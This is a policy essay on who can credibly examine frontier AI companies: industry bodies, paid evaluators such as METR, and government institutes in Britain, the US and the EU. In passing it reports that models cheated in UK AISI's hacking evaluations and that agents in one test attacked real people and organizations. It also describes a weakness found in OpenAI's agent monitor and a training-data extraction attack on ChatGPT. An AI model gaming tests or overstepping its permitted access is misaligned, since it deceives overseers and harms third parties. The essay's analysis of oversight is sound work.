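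Government pressure helps explain why INPO succeeded where early Responsible Care failed. King and Lenox borrow the political scientist Joseph Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The US government has shown it can act against AI companies too. In June 2026 it imposed export controls over concerns about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). But the threat of government action strengthens an industry's rules only if companies can avoid that action by following them, and no law yet gives AI companies that assurance.

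For self-regulation to work, the threat of a law also has to last. An industry that adopts its own rules mainly to avoid a law has less reason to follow them once that threat has passed. When political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, US electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing the waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

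### Where the comparison fails

The small number of frontier companies is not necessarily a problem. INPO has only 22 members, and King and Lenox list its small size among its advantages. Competition is a bigger obstacle, because AI companies have much more to gain from each other's failures than utilities did.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear plants, which use a small number of well-understood designs. If INPO inspected an AI developer every two years and the developer replaced its best model every four months, five of every six models would be released and replaced between inspections. A useful inspection would have to cover how a company develops and monitors all its models, and test each new one.

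We can infer little about the risk from the lack of accidents so far. If each model has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of releasing n models without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−p·n). This falls to 5% when p·n is about 3, so after n safe releases the risk per model could still plausibly be as high as 3/n.

A hundred safe releases would therefore be consistent with a 3% risk per model. To show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 safe releases. US airlines make roughly that many flights in a day or two. The calculation also assumes that every model is equally dangerous. If newer models are more capable and more dangerous, the record of older ones is even weaker evidence that the new ones are safe.

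The nuclear industry had a similar problem. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years without a major accident before Three Mile Island. By the same calculation, that record could not rule out a rate of one major accident every 133 reactor-years. With about 70 reactors in operation, that rate would have meant a major accident about every two years.

Three Mile Island released little radiation, so the nuclear industry could learn from it with fairly little harm to people. The Bhopal gas leak killed thousands before chemical companies acted. Thomas argues that AI rules have to take effect before a disaster, because the damage may be irreversible and too large for anyone to compensate for.

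Frontier AI companies could copy near-miss reporting sooner than the other parts of these schemes, because it doesn't require them to agree on how dangerous a model is or to let rivals inspect their code. Aviation's experience suggests that the people who receive the reports should not also punish mistakes, and that someone needs the authority to act when the same near miss keeps happening.

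## Whether the examiners of safety and ethics can be independent of the companies

Near-miss reports help only if the people who study them are free to publish bad news. Someone who examines an AI company may need its money, permission to see its unreleased models and consent to publish, and may hope to work there. Removing one of these ties leaves the others in place. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

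### Who examines the ethical questions

Outsiders can test for unfair treatment without a company's help if they can use its product. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries in Africa and Europe. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

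When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. Three companies are too few to prove that the publicity caused the improvement, but the contrast with Amazon suggests it did. Gebru was working at Microsoft when the first study appeared, so companies sometimes let employees criticize their products.

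Competitors can also act as examiners. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some with people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever. They spent about $200 and told OpenAI before they published. A rival has the skill for this kind of privacy research, but it also has a reason to examine other companies' products more closely than its own.

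Effects on children are harder to study from outside, because the company holds the records of who uses a product and how. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's research on Instagram, which outsiders could not otherwise have debated. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the survey was small and that journalists had misread it.

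Research on how AI affects work also depends on the companies for data. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people use its models for, which is more than most developers do. But it chooses what to measure, and a count of conversations does not show who lost a job.

Someone also has to decide which values a model follows when people disagree. Anthropic sets out values for its models in a "constitution." In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half the ideas in the public's version matched Anthropic's. A small model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Anthropic still decided how to turn the votes into rules and whether to use them in its products.

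The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that regulators should look at the policy an AI system puts into effect. It warns that without workable public rules, corporate bodies such as Facebook's "Supreme Court", which reviews decisions about users' posts, will probably fill the gap. Better auditing would not resolve this concern, because an independent evaluator who checks whether a model follows its constitution cannot give the company a mandate to write one.

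### What money does to findings

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship much more carefully than anyone has in AI. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled comparisons of company-funded and other studies of drugs and medical devices. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. They did no worse on the usual quality checks, so a reviewer relying on those checks would have missed the difference. Some of the difference may be innocent, since companies may choose to test products that are more likely to work.

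Companies can also influence the evidence by deciding what to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) looked at 74 antidepressant trials that drug makers had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials only because the companies had to give their results to a regulator.

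The tobacco industry is the extreme case. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) compared 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the articles did not explain the gap. Tobacco companies may have found scientists who already agreed with them instead of changing anyone's mind, but readers would have been misled either way.

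The tobacco industry funded some research through a common fund, the Council for Tobacco Research, which had a board of scientific advisers. Internal documents later showed that the companies' lawyers had selected some of the projects themselves. Pooled funding therefore protects researchers only if the companies that pay do not choose the projects.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, see similar strategies in the way large technology companies fund universities. They argue that the money helps companies look responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, shape the questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics. They also found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had received money from these companies.

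That count measures how common company money is at four elite universities, which may be unusual. It doesn't measure whether the money influences research, since a professor can take a grant for work on computer chips and still criticize facial recognition. Measuring that influence would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers on the same question, as Barnes and Bero did.

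Leniency matters more in safety testing than it may seem. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a strict evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

If a friendlier evaluator passes 70% of dangerous models, a model that passes has a 7.6% chance of being dangerous, not much better than the original 10%. Choosing honest evaluators isn't enough to prevent this, because a company can get nearly the same result by hiring five strict, honest ones and publishing only the best verdict. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous model gets at least one pass 67% of the time, and a model with a published pass has a 7% chance of being dangerous.

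### Scrutiny from inside

Companies have tried to set up their own critics. In March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on questions such as facial recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it. The company said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council was due to meet only four times that year, so it would have struggled to follow Google's products closely.

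Gebru had by then moved to Google, where she co-led an AI ethics team. In 2020 she and colleagues inside and outside the company wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

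Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before their deadline, although Google's reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters answered that Google often approved papers at equally short notice. Academic reviewers accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021.

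Dean's criticisms of the paper may have been fair. But an academic who disagrees with a reviewer can try another journal, while Gebru's reviewers worked for the company whose products depended on the technology she criticized. Google promised to change how it reviewed research and put its work on responsible AI under a new leader, Marian Croak. It also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru founded a research institute with $3.7 million from foundations, so some of this scrutiny continued outside Google, but without access to Google's systems.

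OpenAI has closed other teams besides the one behind the 20% pledge. In October 2024, it disbanded a group that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI. The group's head, Miles Brundage, left partly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded a small team that had worked on explaining and upholding the company's mission, and moved its staff to other jobs.

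OpenAI had meanwhile given a board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, the power to delay a release over safety concerns, which is more authority than any of the closed teams had. But the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for its information, and power over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, which happened during a test. In October 2025, OpenAI also set up a council of eight outside experts to advise it on questions about young people and mental health, but the company still makes the decisions.

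### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the best example of outside scrutiny so far. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses money from AI companies and gifts from frontier companies' employees, though the companies give it a lot of free access to their models. According to its *Updates* page, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need an AI company's money.

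The conditions of review have varied. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 for a March 2026 review. METR's review of the February report on automated research was more limited. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit it.

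METR staff spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's data and held about 15 interviews for the assessment published in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined work equaled about two and a half full-time jobs, and they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that during the assessment, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools.

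This access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

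A gap of 0.03 would normally be trivial, but it mattered here because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. The public wording placed the company below that threshold, while the private wording left room for doubt. Outsiders would not have known about the difference without someone who could read both versions.

METR's own estimate was also about 2, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. On a combined score from many benchmarks, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The team also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers cannot judge how far it should raise their estimate from 1.4 toward 2.

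According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's worry about helping its rivals is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the race that safety rules are meant to slow. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything embarrassing about its research.

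Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that lawmakers could see the full evidence without revealing it to competitors.

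METR refused payment but still had other ties to Anthropic. Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. That check could have provided one of the figures most obviously missing from the funding debate. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in the future if it criticized redactions. Its openness about these problems is a good sign, although it does not remove the conflicts.

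METR has also looked inside OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, it and Redwood Research described a three-week exercise that found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, as a complete audit would require.

METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI, so its reviews don't cover hiring bias, children or jobs. Its access to AI companies also makes it a target. In 2026, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with near-employee access to a frontier company needs much better security than an ordinary research group.

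### Which remedy removes which conflict

The best evidence on how to hire examiners comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than those at the other factories to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

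The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to recheck than AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Still, the auditors in both groups were much the same kind of people, and the reports changed because the factory no longer chose or paid the auditors.

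| Remedy | Conflict it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing a paying client | The company still controls access; the payers may control the fund |
| Random assignment | The company's choice of a lenient examiner | Few evaluators are qualified |
| Licensing | A lenient examiner's ability to keep finding clients | The licensing agency may be lenient too |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job at the company | Experts may avoid examining work |
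| Publication rights | The company's veto over bad news | Redaction of trade secrets |
| Protected access | The need for the company's permission | Risks to privacy and security |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees' fear of losing their jobs or shares | Only people who see a problem can report it |

Anthropic's June framework for new laws includes some version of most of these. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. They would get access to models and unredacted reports, as well as answers to reasonable questions. They would then publish a review, including their opinion of any redactions, and could criticize the company's conduct. They could not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost.

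The framework also covers "evaluator shopping", the problem in the example of the five strict evaluators. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and randomly assign the top-rated ones to high-stakes cases. Heavy redactions would undermine these ratings, since evaluators cannot show rigorous reasoning about evidence they have to hide. The agency would need to read the unredacted reports.

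Anthropic suggests pooled funding and cooling-off periods only as possible additions. The companies should be able to afford a common fund. Contributions of $140 million a year, about twice what METR raised in six months, would equal 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The fund would need a board that the companies did not control, or it could repeat the history of the Council for Tobacco Research.

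A cooling-off period, such as a one-year ban on examiners joining a company they had examined, would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. But it could also discourage talented people from becoming examiners, unless the fund paid them enough to make up for it. This drawback would be more serious than it looks because the field is so small, as the job changes among the Carnegie study's contributors suggest.

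Google has proposed a supervised industry body and wants established audit firms to carry out its yearly audits. Pielemeier and colleagues note that the proposal gives audited companies three procedural protections. A large firm with thousands of clients does not depend on any one developer's fee, which reduces its financial conflict of interest. But because the reports would be confidential, the public could not judge whether an auditor had been lenient.

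Large accounting firms often sell other services to the companies they audit. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same client. AI evaluation needs a similar rule. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture has a large partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Anthropic's models, so someone other than the two companies should judge whether Accenture meets that standard.

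These proposals do little to address ethical questions. The evaluators in Anthropic's framework would examine only catastrophic risks. Researchers who study bias or effects on children would still have to rely on public products and the company's goodwill, which it can withdraw. In 2021, Facebook, citing users' privacy, disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements.

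The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to children. A similar right to AI developers' usage records would stop companies from choosing who can study those records. It would have to protect the people whose conversations are in them, perhaps by letting researchers run their analyses on the company's computers without taking any data away.

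Whistleblowers can reveal problems that examiners didn't know to ask about. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Anthropic's framework would forbid retaliation, require anonymous internal reporting channels for employees and contractors, and ban contracts that restrict good-faith reports to the authorities.

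California's SB 53 already forbids some retaliation, but its main protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem, or someone worried about a chatbot's effect on teenagers, might have to rely on older, more general laws. Haugen, whose documents about Instagram had nothing to do with mass casualties, took them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and argued that Facebook had misled its investors.

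## Whether governments have the knowledge and staying power

Legislators can give public examiners the right to see a company's unreleased models, a right METR lacks. City Journal and other skeptics doubt that officials would know how to use it. To judge a frontier model, a government needs experts who can test it, computing power to run the tests, access before release and the legal power to demand that access. Britain, the United States and the EU each have a body with some of these, but none has all four.

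| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 2023 | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Its $10 million a year would pay for about 33 people at $300,000 each | 36 in the unit that evaluates models |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | Lawyers dispute whether its powers reach them |
| Work so far | More than 30 frontier systems studied by late 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Two companies questioned, no finished case |
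| Largest fine | None | None | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue |

### Britain's testers

UK AISI is the best evidence that a government can hire people who understand frontier models. The institute reported in its updates that it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, six months after its launch. A speaker in a January 2026 parliamentary debate, published by Westminster Brief, said it had more researchers than anywhere else in the world, presumably meaning other governments' institutes.

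The institute works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft under voluntary agreements. It has tested models before release, including a version of Claude Opus 4.5, and has attacked the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. The companies would gain nothing from this work if the institute had little skill.

AISI's hacking tests show that AI models' hacking ability has improved very quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model AISI tested completed 16 steps on average. In December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access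 at the start. The result therefore doesn't show how often they would break into a well-defended company's network, but it gave the British government evidence of a large jump in ability.

The institute has also corrected its own forecasts. It measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May newer models had exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first estimate implies that task length grows 2.8 times, and the second 5.9 times.

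Testers can still get a misleading result. UK AISI found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and found that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom used to be senior AI officials at US government agencies, say there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI. Companies have the same problem when they test their own models.

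Government tests can also cause harm. During a routine evaluation at UK AISI in 2026, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why the model Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software, and changed its security measures. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures that summer, so the incident doesn't show that officials are less competent than developers. A government that demands access to more dangerous models for testing will need much stronger containment.

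### The American center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used to justify regulation and censorship. FedScoop expected its main role to stay about the same. It was renamed again after Trump signed an order in September 2026, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

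CAISI is the industry's main contact in the government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The two jobs can conflict, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign regulator argue for stricter rules.

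The center's access has grown. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Digital Policy Alert says the new agreements allow testing in classified environments.

Trump's June 2 order on previews of new models gave this work a larger purpose. It called for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Officials must consult NIST, among other agencies, on how to decide which models qualify, ANSI (2026) explains, but the order rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the framework might build on CAISI's existing tests because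 much of the government's technical expertise is there.

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its agreements. The administration hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

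Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the center had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. Some work is still public, since NIST lists a draft guide on measuring how much AI helps people, open for comment until February 2027. But the model reviews that NIST lists for 2026 are of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, rather than the American models the government tests before release.

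### The EU's 36 evaluators

The EU AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. It gained the power to enforce these demands on August 2, 2026, when the unit responsible had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The whole office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers, economists and administrators.

That may be enough people to test models, but not to do the unit's other work as well. If ten developers each replaced their best model every four months, the unit would have 30 new models to test each year. Over 46 working weeks, 36 people could spend about 55 person-weeks on each model, twice what METR spent on its assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Work on incident reports, safety frameworks and legal cases would quickly use up that time.

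In October, the office used its powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the hacks had affected organizations in the EU. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI could have threatened a fine if the companies had refused to answer.

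If the Commission opens formal investigations in December or January, that will be five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure. An investigation could still improve security at both companies, but it is too slow a way to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Pay, computing and permission

Governments pay much less than the companies they examine. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 a year, or about $194,000, and the main US federal pay scale had a maximum of about $195,000 in 2025. The 2023 estimate of what a safety researcher costs OpenAI or Anthropic implies a salary of about $300,000, and company shares can be worth far more. Nguyen and colleagues expect talent to be the scarcest resource for any new oversight body.

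UK AISI has recruited well despite this, including from DeepMind, probably because some researchers want to do public work and see models from several companies. Keeping them is harder. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, now leads Resolution, an alignment research organization.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for testing than for research. In UK AISI's December test, the median run by the newer OpenAI model cost $168. Experiments that retrain large models cost far more, and governments can be slow to buy the machines. Britain announced its Isambard-AI supercomputer in September 2023 and opened the full machine in July 2025. That is fast for a public project, but developers could have released five generations of models in that time. Renting computing power from a cloud company is quicker, but it can make a government a customer of the companies it examines.

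Staff and computers are of limited use if developers can withhold their models. In 2024, a committee of British MPs found that some had done so, and it asked the next government to name them, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. Companies still grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A company that expects a bad result can delay the test or offer a less capable version.

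Britain has been reluctant to change this. When asked in October 2025 whether UK AISI would get binding powers, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The Tony Blair Institute warns that many of those regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to do so. A regulator of banks or hospitals is also badly placed to examine a model before anyone uses it.

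### How long a law takes

The table compares the time governments took over several measures with the four months in which a developer might replace its best model.

| Measure | Starting point | Took effect | Months | Model generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 63 | 16 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 5–6 |
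| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| Trump's order on previews of new models | Order, June 2026 | Voluntary framework complete, August 2026 | 2 | Less than 1 |

Some developers are faster still. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 and followed it with GLM-5.3 after 59 days. But the EU's figure overstates the delay, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, responding to new technology before the law was finished.

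Counting generations also understates how much models change. An ability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in the T months legislators spend on a law. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could handle tasks about six times as long by the time SB 53 took effect, and they will handle tasks about 26 times as long by the time RAISE does. With the earlier estimate of eight months, the factors are about three and seven. These figures cover only one kind of ability, and a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

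The delay matters more for requirements that may be out of date before they apply, such as a computing threshold or a list of tests. A duty to report incidents or give evaluators access can remain useful through many generations of models.

### Reversals in Washington

President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months, from October 2023 to January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the order's mandatory safety reports regular, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the department finished the rule. About 16 months later, he asked developers for early access to their models but did not require it.

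The administration still did not favor regulation after the change in June. When companies signed the White House accord in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A developer deciding whether to build an expensive testing program could not easily have predicted what Washington would want a year later.

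Some of the practical work survived these reversals. CAISI still tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under agreements that began in 2024. UK AISI survived a change of governing party the same year. The minister responsible, Kyle (2025), told MPs that its 2025 change of name from "Safety" to "Security" signaled a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The British government has been less consistent about legislation, and its promised rules for the most powerful models had not appeared by early 2026.

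Companies abandon policies too. OpenAI's superalignment team lasted about ten months. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, almost twice as long as Biden's order. A president can drop an order about as easily as a company can rewrite its policy. Repealing a law takes more votes and time, though legislators can weaken it. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses.

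### Borrowed staff, fees and flexible rules

Governments can get around their pay scales by borrowing staff, as INPO did for nuclear inspections. A company could keep paying an engineer who spent a year at a testing institute. But the engineer would expect to return to that company, so they should not judge its models or see its rivals' secrets. Researchers borrowed from universities and nonprofits have fewer conflicts of interest, but they may have less experience with the largest models.

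Fees from the industry could pay for permanent experts. Raising CAISI's budget to UK AISI's $80 million would cost developers another $70 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies since 1992 to pay for more reviewers, and Congress gave it deadlines in return. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

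The FDA's review deadlines may have compromised safety. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI agency with thirty days to review a model would face similar pressure. Legislators could reduce it by letting the agency extend a review when it found signs of danger.

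Rules that set outcomes and leave the methods to guidance, as the EU's partly do, can also keep up with new models. A law might require developers to keep the risk that their models help someone make a biological weapon below a certain level, while an agency updates the accepted tests every few months. But if the agency's staff couldn't tell when a developer's preferred test was too easy, companies would in effect write the details of the rules themselves.

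### What governments can do well

Staying power matters more for funding research than inside knowledge of unreleased models. Officials can ask outside experts to choose projects, and philanthropists can keep a team together if a new government withdraws its support.

The difference in speed is a reason to put lasting duties in law and technical details in guidance that is updated often. Legislators can require developers to report dangerous incidents, give examiners access and stop selling a model that fails its tests, without knowing how to run those tests. Executive orders are a poor substitute for legislation, except in an emergency or as a trial, because developers have reason to expect the next president to cancel them.

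Testing models is the hardest task for a government. UK AISI has shown that government experts can do it, at least when testing models' hacking abilities, and governments also have classified knowledge about weapons and attackers that private evaluators lack. To test models reliably, a country would need expertise like Britain's and legal powers like the EU's, extended to clearly cover unreleased models.

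Public testers could also examine everyday effects on people, which companies have less reason to study. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public won't trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. UK AISI has studied AI's effects on voters and on workers' productivity, while CAISI's mission focuses on national security. Interruptions badly disrupt testing for any of these risks. If a new government closed its institute and reopened it a year later, the institute would have missed about three generations of models from each leading developer and would have to rehire its experts.
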